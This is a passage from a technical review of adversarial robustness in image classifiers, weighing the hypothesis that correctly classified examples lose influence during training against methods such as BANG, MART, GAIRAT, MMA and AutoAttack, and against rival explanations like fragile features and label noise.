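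Nobody appears to have published a re-evaluation of BANG with rescaled scores or a strong iterative attack. Akhtar and Mian included the method in their survey as a response to one proposed cause of adversarial examples, but did not test it. The evidence for BANG therefore comes mainly from one set of experiments with two small networks, and the attack that produced the most impressive numbers was mostly not working.

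## Other ways to keep the boundary away from correct examples

BANG rescales the gradients without changing the loss or the training images. Other methods change the loss, or move the training images towards the boundary before each weight update. Several of these also preserve the influence of correctly classified examples. But MART and GAIRAT, two variants of adversarial training, reduce the influence of the examples that the network handles best, and their developers also reported gains in robustness. If correct examples were vulnerable mainly because they had too little influence, these two methods should have made networks less robust.

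### Training on pairs of examples

Differential training, which Nar and colleagues designed to solve the problem with the bias, applies the loss to pairs of examples, one from each class. If s(x) is the network's score for an example of class +1 and s(y) its score for an example of class −1, the loss of the pair is

log(1 + e^(−(s(x) − s(y)))).

In a linear classifier, each update then depends only on x − y. For the earlier points (11, 1) and (9, 1), the difference is (2, 0), so training that starts from zero never puts weight on the second coordinate. Nar and colleagues proved that w converges to the maximum-margin direction if a linear boundary can separate the classes. They set the bias afterwards to put the boundary midway between the closest scores of the two classes. For the two points, the input margin rises from 0.196 to 1. A pair's influence on the updates still falls towards zero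 as the gap between its scores grows, so the margin improves without confident examples gaining influence.

In neural networks, this loss did not produce a large input margin. Nar and colleagues suggest that the features can be far apart while small changes to an image still move them a long way. They therefore switched to a squared loss:

(s(x) − s(y) − 1)².

A pair now pushes its two scores apart while the gap is below 1 and together once it is above 1. Averaged over all pairs, the loss equals

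(average gap − 1)² + variance of s(x) + variance of s(y).

Each example of class +1 keeps contributing until its score is exactly 1 above the other class's average, however confidently the network classifies it.

Nar and colleagues tested this loss on their CIFAR-10 task of telling planes from horses. A few per cent of the 25 million possible pairs of training images were enough for training. Test accuracy was 94.65%, compared with 93.65% for cross-entropy, a difference of 20 images out of 2,000. PGD found adversarial examples close to the training images for the cross-entropy network, but for the network trained with differential training it needed much larger changes to most images. Results on test images were almost the same. A second attack, by Carlini and Wagner, also succeeded less often against the network trained with differential training.

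A saturated softmax is an unlikely explanation for these results, because the loss keeps the typical gap between scores near 1. But both attacks follow gradients, so an attack that doesn't need them would have been a useful check. The experiment also doesn't show that the pairs matter. An ordinary squared loss with targets of ½ and −½, equal weight for the two classes and a freely fitted bias gives the same two variances plus half the first term. Differential training in this form is therefore close to ordinary squared loss. Nar and colleagues expected other standard losses to fail as cross-entropy had, but they didn't report testing any.

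### Margin losses and limits on the scores

One simple way to keep a correctly classified example influential is to subtract a constant β from the score of its correct class during training. With two classes, the example's weight becomes 1/(1 + e^(m−β)), where m is the logit margin. If β = 5, an example with a margin of 5 has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.0067. But the network can offset β by scaling up all its scores, which doesn't move the boundary. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (Guo and Zhang, 2021) describes several face-recognition methods that partly prevent this scaling by fixing the length of the last layer's weights, though this doesn't guarantee a large input margin.

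In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues proposed training the network to increase the estimated input margin directly. This estimate is m(x) / ‖g‖, the logit margin divided by its slope at the image, so the network can't increase it just by scaling up its scores. A correct example keeps contributing to training however small its cross-entropy loss is, unless the method sets a target distance and the example has reached it.

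The formula's weakness is that it uses the slope only at the image itself. Suppose an image has a logit margin of 3 and a slope of 0.1, which puts the estimated boundary 30 units away. If the slope rises to 10 at a distance of 0.5, the real boundary is only about 0.8 away. A network could therefore learn to be flat at each training image and steep just beyond it. Guo and Zhang describe a version by Yan and colleagues that, like DeepFool, repeats the estimate along a path. This version is more accurate but takes more computation. *MMA Training* concluded that methods based on local slopes had not yet achieved strong robustness.

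Label smoothing and penalties on the logits limit the scores instead. With two classes, label smoothing might set the target probability of the correct class to 0.95 instead of 1, which makes the example weight

1/(1 + e^m) − 0.05.

This weight reaches zero at a logit margin of about 2.9. At a margin of 5, it is −0.043, about six times the size of the ordinary weight of 0.0067 but in the opposite direction. A logit penalty, such as the one in spectral decoupling, has a similar effect. Confident correct examples regain influence under both methods, but their influence lowers their own logit margins. A lower logit margin comes with a larger input margin only if the slope falls by a larger factor than the logit margin, and neither method controls the slope directly.

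### How adversarial training restores an example's weight

Standard adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues set out in 2017, changes the examples and keeps the loss. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Run an attack, usually PGD, to find a perturbation of each image that raises the loss as much as possible within a size limit c.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images, with their original labels.
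3. Update the network's weights and move on to the next batch.

A linear classifier shows what this does to a correct example. The worst perturbation of Euclidean length c moves the example straight towards the boundary and lowers its logit margin by c‖w‖. The example weight is therefore

1/(1 + e^(m − c‖w‖)).

If the example's input margin is r, then m = r‖w‖, and the exponent becomes (r − c)‖w‖. The sign of the exponent depends on whether the boundary is farther away than the attack can reach. For an example at a distance of 0.5 from the boundary, the weights are:

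| Length of w | Logit margin | Ordinary training | c = 0.4 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.000045 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.018 | 0.98 |

When w has length 20, a perturbation of 0.4 multiplies the example's weight by about 2,600. In ordinary training, the network can make the weight negligible by doubling all its scores. It can still do this when c = 0.4, but the weight falls more slowly as the scores grow. When c = 0.6, larger scores increase the weight, so the network can reduce it only by moving the boundary farther from the example.

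Perturbing the training points also changes which features the classifier uses. Suppose one training point has a first coordinate of 1 and 100 other coordinates of 0.2, and the other class has the same point with every sign reversed. Ordinary training converges to weights proportional to the first point. An attacker can then reach the decision boundary by changing every coordinate by only 5/21, or about 0.24. If training allows changes of up to 0.3 per coordinate, an attacker can reverse the sign of every weak coordinate, so these coordinates no longer help. The best classifier then uses only the first coordinate, and the attacker must change it by 1 to reach the boundary.

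However, the Euclidean distance to the boundary falls from 2.24 to 1, because the hundred weak coordinates had helped against attacks limited in Euclidean length. Adversarial training therefore moves the boundary farther away in the norm it trains for, but can bring it closer in another norm.

Once every perturbed example is correct, the weights shrink again. Nar and colleagues compare adversarial training to inflating each training point by a fixed amount, and argue that cross-entropy can still leave the boundary close to the inflated points. In terms of the stalling hypothesis, adversarial training makes examples lose their influence at a distance c from the boundary instead of at the boundary.

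### Convergence with large step sizes

The most recent results on this later stage in linear classifiers come from *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026). The paper assumes that a linear boundary can separate all the perturbed examples, limits the largest change to any coordinate, and uses cross-entropy loss. It proves that gradient descent with any constant step size approaches the direction that gives the perturbed examples the largest possible Euclidean margin. Earlier work had proved this only for step sizes that shrink exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, which nobody uses in practice.

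The error in the direction shrinks at least as fast as ln(ln t)/ln t, and Feng and Paudice showed that this rate can't be improved in general. Ignoring constants, the error is about 0.19 after a million steps, compared with 0.07 for the 1/ln t rate of ordinary training. Their example has two points of the same class, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), and a perturbation limit of ¼. The best direction uses only the first coordinate. The worst perturbation reduces the first point's second coordinate to zero but leaves the other point's at ¼, so training on that other point keeps increasing the classifier's weight on the second coordinate. The increases shrink, but their total grows like ln(ln t), which slows convergence.

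Large steps also help less in adversarial training than in ordinary training. For linear classifiers trained on unperturbed data, a step size chosen to suit the number of steps T can reduce the loss to roughly 1/T². Feng and Paudice proved that no constant step size guarantees a small adversarial loss after T steps on every dataset. The weak coordinates are the cause. In the example with a hundred of them, each coordinate pushes its weight up by an amount proportional to 0.2, but once the weight is positive, the perturbation pulls it down by an amount proportional to 0.3 − 0.2. The weights therefore jump back and forth around zero, and each jump gives the attacker a little more to exploit. In Feng and Paudice's construction, the loss rises infinitely often.

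The construction is a worst case, and for T = 100 it needs 1.6 billion weak coordinates. On any fixed dataset that meets the assumptions, the loss still falls to zero at a rate of about 1/t, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Neural networks rarely reach the stage that this theory describes. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that residual networks large enough to fit CIFAR-10 perfectly in ordinary training hardly reached zero error on perturbed training images within 100 epochs. When each pixel could change by up to 16/255, the networks had difficulty fitting even the unperturbed images. Many examples therefore keep large weights throughout adversarial training, and the order in which the network fits them matters.

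Feng and Paudice also trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, including a residual network and a vision transformer. They measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights. In ordinary training, sharpness generally rose and then hovered around 2 divided by the step size. In adversarial training, it rose, began to oscillate and then tended to fall. Adding small random perturbations to the images did not have this effect, so the effect seems to come from choosing perturbations that raise the loss. But Feng and Paudice didn't measure distances to the boundary, and a loss that is flat with respect to the network's weights can still be steep with respect to the pixels.

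### Which examples should count most?

If a network can't fit every perturbed image, giving all of them equal importance might not be the best way to train it. Wang and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training). *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes their motivating experiment. They used PGD to train a network to 87% training accuracy, then selected the 13% of images it misclassified and an equal number it classified correctly. When they repeated the training without perturbing the misclassified images, robustness fell drastically. Leaving the selected correctly classified images unperturbed instead made only a slight difference.

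The second test still perturbed about 85% of the correct images as usual, and these may have compensated for the rest, so the result may not mean that correct examples matter little. A fairer test of the group would have left every correct image unperturbed.

MART's loss has two parts. The main part applies to every perturbed image and adds a penalty on the most probable wrong class to the usual cross-entropy. With only two classes, this simply doubles the cross-entropy. The other part penalises differences between the network's predictions for the original and perturbed images, multiplied by

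λ(1 − p),

where p is the probability of the correct class for the original image. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the original setting as λ = 6. An image with p = 0.95 then gets a factor of 0.3, while one with p = 0.2 gets 4.8.

The factor 1 − p equals the cross-entropy example weight. MART therefore deliberately adds the kind of weighting that Rozsa and colleagues blamed for stalling, but combines it with perturbations that already restore some influence to correct examples.

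*A3T* (2022) argues for the opposite of MART's treatment of misclassified images. It attributes many mistakes to nearby examples of another class, and uses milder perturbations for misclassified images so that they distort the boundary less. BANG's best settings on CIFAR-10 also boosted misclassified images less than correct ones, and Ramesh and colleagues found that leaving out hard images made the easier ones more robust. The disagreement with MART may depend on whether a misclassified image is a useful difficult case or one the network can fit only by bending the boundary around it.

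GAIRAT, which *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* introduced, instead emphasises images near the boundary, whether or not they are correct. It estimates an image's distance from the number of PGD steps κ that the perturbed image withstands, out of a maximum of K. The weight on its loss is

½ × [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))],

where λ is now a setting that shifts the whole curve. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that withstands three steps gets a weight of 0.98, one that withstands seven gets 0.018 and one that withstands all ten gets 0.000045. GAIRAT then rescales the weights so that they average 1 in each batch. Training starts with equal weights, because distances mean little before the network has learned a reasonable boundary.

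Written differently, the formula is

1/(1 + e^z), with z = 20κ/K − 10 − 2λ.

This is the cross-entropy example weight, with the number of attack steps in place of the logit margin. "Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training" (GAIRAT) argues that this explicit weighting is necessary because networks trained on worst-case perturbations learn to avoid very large losses. The loss alone then no longer clearly separates the important examples from the unimportant ones.

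"Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training" (GAIRAT) also argues that correct examples have too much influence late in training. As the network classifies more perturbed images correctly, they outweigh the few that are still wrong. Robust accuracy on test images then falls even though the network is still improving on its training set, a problem known as robust overfitting. With standard adversarial training, a large residual network had 51.96% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint and 46.73% at the end of training. GAIRAT raised these figures to 57.81% and 53.76%, but did not stop the decline. Its final accuracy on unperturbed images was 85.49%, about a point lower than with standard adversarial training. The attack was 20-step PGD, which could change each pixel by up to 0.031, or about 8/255, of the brightness range.

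### A separate distance for each example

MART and GAIRAT change how much each example counts but keep the same size limit for every perturbation. *MMA Training* argues that using the same limit for every image is a problem. If the limit is smaller than an image's input margin, lowering the loss of the perturbed image raises a lower bound on the margin. If the limit is larger, training raises only an upper bound, so the margin itself might not grow.

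MMA, short for max-margin adversarial training, therefore moves each correct image only as far as the boundary. Its objective adds up

max(0, d_max − input margin)

over the correct images, plus the usual classification loss for the misclassified ones. To increase an image's margin, it searches for the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary and lowers the cross-entropy loss there. If the loss at that boundary point falls, the point moves to the correct side and the boundary retreats from the image.

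MMA uses a slightly cautious definition of the boundary, the place where the correct class has a probability of exactly ½. The example weight there is also ½, so every correct image with a margin below d_max has the same weight in this part of the loss, however close it is to the boundary. Images with margins above d_max have zero weight in this part. Of the methods here, MMA most directly prevents correct examples from losing influence as the network becomes confident.

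When used alone, this objective made the loss so flat around each image that the boundary was hard to find with PGD during training. The final version therefore gives one third of the total weight to the loss on unperturbed images and two thirds to the MMA objective.

The researchers measured the input margins of 500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images after every epoch. With standard adversarial training and a Euclidean limit of 2.5, some images ended up more than 2.5 from the boundary, but 37.8% had margins below 0.05. With MMA, 20.4% had margins that small. These percentages include misclassified images, which have a margin of zero by definition, so they don't show how many correct images stayed near the boundary. The results still show that adversarial training with a fixed limit can leave many training images with almost no margin while giving others a larger margin than the limit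 requires.

These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 test images, with limits given in units of 1/255 per pixel:

| Training | Unperturbed | Attack of 8 | Attack of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 8 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Fixed limit of 16 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| Fixed limit of 24 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| Limit grows from 0 to 24 | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% |
| MMA, d_max = 32 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
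| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

With a fixed limit of 24, the network did little better than guessing. Increasing the limit gradually made training work, as expected from the argument about upper and lower bounds. MMA worked without this schedule and lost much less accuracy on unperturbed images than training with a limit of 16. But at the standard attack size of 8, MMA beat ordinary adversarial training by less than one percentage point and trailed TRADES by nearly six. Keeping correct examples influential therefore isn't enough to make a network the most robust at a given attack size.

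The test used 320 PGD attacks per image: 10 targeted the network itself, and 310 came from attacks on other networks. The researchers also tried an attack that needs no gradients on 100 images, and it found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. This makes severe gradient masking unlikely. But because all 320 main attacks were versions of PGD, they could share the same weaknesses.

### Testing with AutoAttack

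*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduced AutoAttack because these weaknesses were common. An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four of the test's attacks:

- A version of PGD that maximises the cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows and restarts from the best point so far.
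- The same method with the scale-independent loss described earlier, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the shortest perturbation that crosses the boundary, also for nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and needs only the network's scores.

Changing the self-adjusting attack's loss from cross-entropy to the untargeted version of the scale-independent loss lowered average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53% on the same set of networks. The full combination of attacks lowered the reported robust accuracy of 13 networks by more than ten percentage points. Gains of a few points under PGD, such as those of GAIRAT, are smaller than this kind of measurement error.

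*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* examined GAIRAT with a simpler change. Its authors retrained the network on CIFAR-10 and multiplied the scores by 10 while PGD searched for a perturbation. They compared the results with the figures that GAIRAT's developers had reported. The table also includes friendly adversarial training, which *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduced and which uses milder perturbations that only just cause a mistake:

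| Training | Reported robust accuracy | With scores multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

Multiplying the scores made the attack weaker against the other two networks but stronger against GAIRAT. If we take the lower figure in each row, GAIRAT goes from seven points ahead of standard adversarial training to about three points behind. The comparison isn't exact, because the two columns come from different research groups, which may have used different networks for standard adversarial training. GAIRAT kept over 43% robust accuracy, so this was a much smaller failure than that of the fast gradient sign method against BANG. Giving PGD 200 steps instead of 20 had barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy, so a longer search alone would not have revealed the problem.

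The evaluation attributes the drop to stronger gradients, but this version of PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so a larger gradient wouldn't change its steps. More likely, multiplying the scores causes the drop by changing the gradient's direction. Suppose the correct class has a score of 1, its closest rival 0.8 and eight other classes 0. Under cross-entropy, the closest rival then gets only 22% of the total weight on rival classes, so the attack tries to raise the scores of all nine. After multiplication by 10, that rival gets 99.7%, and the attack aims almost entirely for a tie between it and the correct class. GAIRAT probably produces such small scores because it gives almost no weight to images that withstand many attack steps, and so does little to raise their logit margins.

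GAIRAT's way of measuring distance could make the problem worse. If PGD fails on an image because it searches in a poor direction, GAIRAT counts the image as far from the boundary and reduces its weight, even if a better attack would find an adversarial example nearby. The developers acknowledged that GAIRAT defends against PGD better than against some other attacks.

Another GAIRAT network, trained with additional, automatically labeled images, kept 59% accuracy under AutoAttack. This is a good result, but it doesn't show whether the weighting works, since extra data alone can improve robustness.

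AutoAttack has become a standard test of robustness. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used it to rank more than 120 networks and invited researchers to submit attacks tailored to particular defences, in case AutoAttack overestimated their robustness. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's perturbations at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple algorithms can detect them almost every time. Detection helps a system that can reject suspicious images, but it doesn't move the boundary farther from the original image.

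## Whether this explains why accurate networks are vulnerable

If stalling were the main cause of vulnerability, a network should become easier to attack as it classifies more of its training examples correctly, and giving those examples more influence should largely solve the problem. Within a single training run, the evidence for the first prediction is mixed. Mickisch and colleagues saw the boundary approach the training images while the network was still learning, but Papyan and colleagues saw it move away from test images after training errors had almost disappeared. Researchers comparing networks of different accuracy usually report accuracy on new images, which is only a rough guide to how much of the training set a network has fitted.

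### Accuracy and robustness across networks

Rozsa, Günther and Boult, who proposed stalling, made one of these comparisons in the same year. In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016), they attacked eight ImageNet networks with validation error rates from 43.2% down to 25.1%. They used 10,000 training images that all eight networks classified correctly, the kind of example that should have stalled. Fooling the more accurate networks generally took larger perturbations. For one photograph of a tiger shark, the perturbation had a Euclidean length of 16 for a 16-layer network and 166 for a more accurate 152-layer one, though both were too small to see.

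Rozsa and colleagues suggested that accurate networks learn features that separate the classes better. Their result doesn't disprove stalling, because the boundary could stall at a different distance in each network. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks become vulnerable by getting more examples right.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, reached the opposite conclusion from 18 ImageNet networks. They attacked correctly classified validation images with iterative methods that succeeded almost every time, and found that more accurate networks tended to need smaller perturbations. AlexNet, the least accurate network in the earlier comparison, was the most robust of the 18. They fitted this formula to six of the networks:

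largest pixel change ≈ 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(error rate).

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this gives about 0.038 for AlexNet, which misclassified 43.1% of images, and 0.011 for NASNet, which misclassified 17.3%.

However, the six networks were those on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network was both more accurate and more robust. Robustness has to fall as accuracy rises along such a frontier, so the trend's direction follows from how Su and colleagues chose the networks. Some of the other twelve do not fit the trend. A small network with only 59.1% accuracy was among the most vulnerable. Within the residual family, accuracy rose from 75.6% with 50 layers to 77.8% with 152, and the deeper networks also withstood slightly larger pixel changes.

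Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the disagreement. The attacks in the 2016 study search along a single direction, so they overestimate the distance to a curved boundary and can make a network with a more curved boundary look more robust. The attacks behind the 2018 formula were stronger, but they pushed each image towards a randomly chosen class, which can be much farther away than the nearest other class. Neither study therefore gives a reliable ranking of input margins.

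*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) tested a much larger sample, 9,360 CIFAR-10 networks from an automated search for good architectures. Accuracy under the fast gradient sign method correlated strongly with ordinary accuracy and only weakly with the number of weights. Some of the correlation with ordinary accuracy is automatic, since a network that misclassifies many unperturbed images can't get many perturbed ones right. Among networks with ordinary accuracy above 85%, accuracy under attack still varied by 22 percentage points. All the networks had also trained on perturbed images, and for only ten epochs, so they are weak evidence about ordinary training.

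More recent work suggests that vulnerability depends on the training method. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with PGD at a limit of 3/255 per pixel. Ordinary training gave 94.1% accuracy on unperturbed images and 3.7% under attack, while adversarial training gave 87.8% and 83.2%. Paiton and colleagues likewise found that the training method affected the distance to the boundary more than test accuracy did. These results are consistent with stalling, which is a claim about training, but adversarial training changes much more than the influence of correct examples.

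### Increasing the influence of confident examples

BANG was the most direct attempt to give correct examples more influence, but its largest apparent improvement was mostly gradient masking. Cubuk and colleagues tried something similar for another reason. They thought networks were vulnerable because the two highest logits were often close together, so they added a penalty on uncertain predictions:

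loss = cross-entropy + λ × entropy of the predicted probabilities.

With two classes, the example weight becomes

(1 − p) + λ × m × p(1 − p),

where m is the logit margin and p the probability of the correct class. They used λ = 4.5 on MNIST. At that setting, an example with a margin of 5 has a weight of 0.16, which is 23 times its weight under cross-entropy alone. A misclassified example with a margin of −2 gets a slightly negative weight, so the penalty shifts influence strongly towards correct examples.

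The penalty improved accuracy against attacks that used the network's own gradients, but did not significantly improve it against black-box attacks, which do not use those gradients. If the boundary had moved well away from the images, both kinds of attack should have become less successful. The difference suggests gradient masking, although Cubuk and colleagues did not test for it directly. Neither method has been shown to remove the vulnerability by giving correct examples more influence, so the second prediction has no clear support.

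Their other measurements suggest that training does not leave the correct examples crowded just past the boundary. For small perturbations of size ε, the share of images misclassified under attack grew roughly like ε^B, with B between 0.9 and 1.3 for the usual gradient attacks. When B is 1, doubling the perturbation doubles that share, which means the images' distances from the boundary are spread evenly near zero. If many images were crowded just past the boundary, a tiny perturbation would cause most of them to be misclassified and doubling it would add few more, so B would be well below 1.

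In one of these tests, which used training images, Cubuk and colleagues randomly shuffled the MNIST labels and trained a network until it classified every training image correctly. B was 1.2, which gave no sign that images cluster near the boundary. But B describes only how the distances are spread and would be the same if every image were ten times closer to the boundary. The test also measured distances with the fast gradient sign method, which overestimates them and could hide any clustering.

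### What other explanations predict

Several other explanations for adversarial examples don't depend on correct examples losing their influence. They differ in what should make a network more robust.

| Explanation | Why the boundary is close | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Stalling | Correct examples stop pushing it away | Giving correct examples more influence |
| Fragile features | The network relies on useful patterns that a small change can reverse | Removing those patterns from the data, or training against such changes |
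| A trade-off in the data | The most accurate boundary is a close one | Accepting lower accuracy |
| Fitted label noise | The boundary bends around mislabelled examples | Removing those examples, or not fitting them |
| Tilted boundaries | The boundary leans towards the data along directions in which they vary little | Penalising sensitivity in those directions |
| High-dimensional geometry | The classes are close together, but random changes rarely reveal it | Little, if the classes really are that close |

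More than one of these explanations could be true of the same network. For instance, a boundary could lean because the network has learned a fragile feature, and stalling could then keep it there.

### Fragile features and the relabelling experiment

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that help them classify new images but mean nothing to people. The researchers define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y = +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, and fragile if an attacker can make that average negative by slightly perturbing the images. Ordinary training favors useful features whether or not they are fragile.

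They tested this by training a network on images that looked mislabelled:

1. Take an image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinarily trained network confidently classifies it as a cat. It still looks like a dog to a person.
3. Label the perturbed image "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

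In one version, they chose the new class at random for each image. In the other, every image of a class got the same new label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%:

| Training images | Accuracy: Ilyas and colleagues | Accuracy: Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% |
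| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed, one fixed new label per class | 43.7% | 33.4% |

The perturbations clearly carried information about the target class. If they had only crossed a boundary that happened to be nearby, they should have taught the new network almost nothing about real cats. The version with random labels may overstate this a little, because the perturbations can also add faint traces of the target's visible features. Such traces can't easily explain the result with fixed labels, where the original visible features are misleading.

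The result also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images, as expected if the networks use the same fragile features.

A second experiment is more directly relevant to stalling. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. To replace each image, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until its features in that network's last hidden layer matched those of the original. Then they trained a new network normally on the rebuilt images. The weights on its training examples still fell as it became confident, but it was much more robust than a network trained on the original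 images.

In the version by Crawford and colleagues, such a network kept 42.2% accuracy under the 3/255 attack, compared with 3.7% for ordinary training on the original images. Falling example weights alone therefore can't account for all the vulnerability at this perturbation size. But changing the data helped only against small perturbations. At 8/255, accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network had again learned to use fragile features because the rebuilt images still contained them.

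The relabelling experiment is also limited because its perturbations pushed images well past the boundary, whereas stalling is about the shortest way across. Crawford and colleagues looked at smaller perturbations by training four more copies of a network with different random starting weights. The copies' predictions should change if a perturbation alters a feature they all use, but should hardly change if it exploits a peculiarity of the original network. They call the second kind of perturbation an adversarial bug, though they expect most cases to fall somewhere in between.

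They measured how much the copies' average prediction changed, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two unperturbed images of the classes involved. Against an ordinarily trained network, 39.6% of successful perturbations at 3/255 scored below 0.1, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Small perturbations are therefore often specific to one network, while larger ones mostly change features that all the copies share.

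When Crawford and colleagues designed perturbations not to affect the copies and repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new networks reached only 11.3% and 7.8% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Random crops, flips and colour changes also restored the original answer in about 86% of cases, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have causes other than fragile features, and bugs of this kind are a clear case.

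Stalling could be one source of bugs, since where the boundary stops would depend partly on the random starting weights. Sharpness in the loss could be another, since Crawford and colleagues found that the loss changes unusually sharply around bugs. They tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. This reduced the share of perturbations scoring below 0.1 from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255. But robust accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%, and the average Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 under adversarial training.

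Fragile features and stalling can also both contribute to the vulnerability, if the network learns a fragile feature early and the gradients then become too small for it to learn a sturdier one. The fragile feature would explain which direction is vulnerable, and the small gradients would explain why the network keeps relying on that feature. The relabelling experiment can't show whether this happens, because it starts from a network that has finished training.

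### When the most accurate boundary is a close one

A fragile feature can be so informative that ignoring it costs accuracy. Suppose each input consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers:

- The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.
- The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

A classifier that uses only the first number is right 84% of the time, and its boundary is a distance of 1 from the average member of each class. The most accurate classifier weights each number by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time, but its boundary is only 0.125 from the average member of each class, so an attacker can cross it by changing the second number by about that much.

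The boundary is close here because that position gives the fewest errors on unperturbed inputs, and stalling plays no part. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this problem and showed that vulnerability depends on the mismatch between how much the data vary in each direction and how far an attacker can move an input in that direction. Training against perturbations makes the classifier behave as if the data varied more in every direction than they do, which reduces its reliance on the second number.

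Ilyas and colleagues report that Tsipras and colleagues (2019) drew a similar conclusion about accuracy and robustness in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.8% with adversarial training, as a trade-off predicts, but this could also mean that robust features are harder to learn from 50,000 images. The trade-off also isn't universal. Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary losses lead to a fragile one. Vardi and colleagues proved something similar for two-layer networks. In such cases the data alone can't explain the vulnerability, because the training method also matters.

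Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed a related explanation, where the boundary tilts towards the data along directions in which the data vary little. In the example above, the tilt improves accuracy because the second number contains information about the class. Training can also tilt a boundary for no benefit, as it did with the untreated bias and the points (11, 1) and (9, 1). In the relabelling experiment, a new network learned to recognise ordinary images from the perturbations. It couldn't have done so if they lay only along directions with no information about the class, so useless tilting can't be the whole explanation for CIFAR-10.

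Tilting is compatible with a weak form of stalling. In Melamed and colleagues' two-layer networks, small gradients prolonged the effect of the steep slope in the unused directions but didn't create that slope.

### Fitting mislabelled examples

Sanyal and colleagues argue that networks become vulnerable by fitting incorrect labels. If a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", a network that fits the whole training set must classify a small region among the dogs as "cat". New images rarely fall in that region, so test accuracy hardly suffers, but an attacker can search for it. If 1% of labels are wrong and an attacker can move a given image to the position of any of 100 training examples, there is a 63% chance that at least one of those examples is mislabelled.

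The distance between real images is usually much larger than the size of an imperceptible perturbation, so the islands would have to extend well beyond the mislabelled images to explain why accurate networks are vulnerable. This is possible in a deep network, where a change made for one image can affect many others, but it doesn't necessarily follow from the simple picture.

Label noise and stalling both predict that a network becomes more vulnerable while it fits its last few training examples. The label noise explanation is that hard examples have too much influence, while the stalling explanation is that easy examples have too little. Ramesh and colleagues found that easy subsets gave more robust networks than random ones, which fits both explanations. Correcting the wrong labels while keeping the same images would distinguish them better. If the network remained just as vulnerable, label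 noise would not be the cause.

### Why random noise misses adversarial directions

An image can be close to the boundary and still withstand large random changes, because random noise is spread over every direction, while an attacker can move the image straight toward the boundary. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and a distance r away. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can bring the image closer to it. If the noise has length R in d dimensions, this part is typically about R/√d.

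A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and √3,072 is about 55. If the shortest adversarial perturbation has length r, noise of length 10r therefore typically moves the image only about 10r/55, or 0.18r, towards or away from the boundary. To cross the boundary, the image would have to move more than five times that far towards it, which happens less than once in 50 million tries.

The same calculation applies to Szegedy and colleagues' digits. Their adversarial perturbations for one network had a Euclidean length of about 1.6. The random noise was longer, at about 2.8, but moved an image by only about 0.1 in any given direction, so it isn't surprising that the noise caused no errors.

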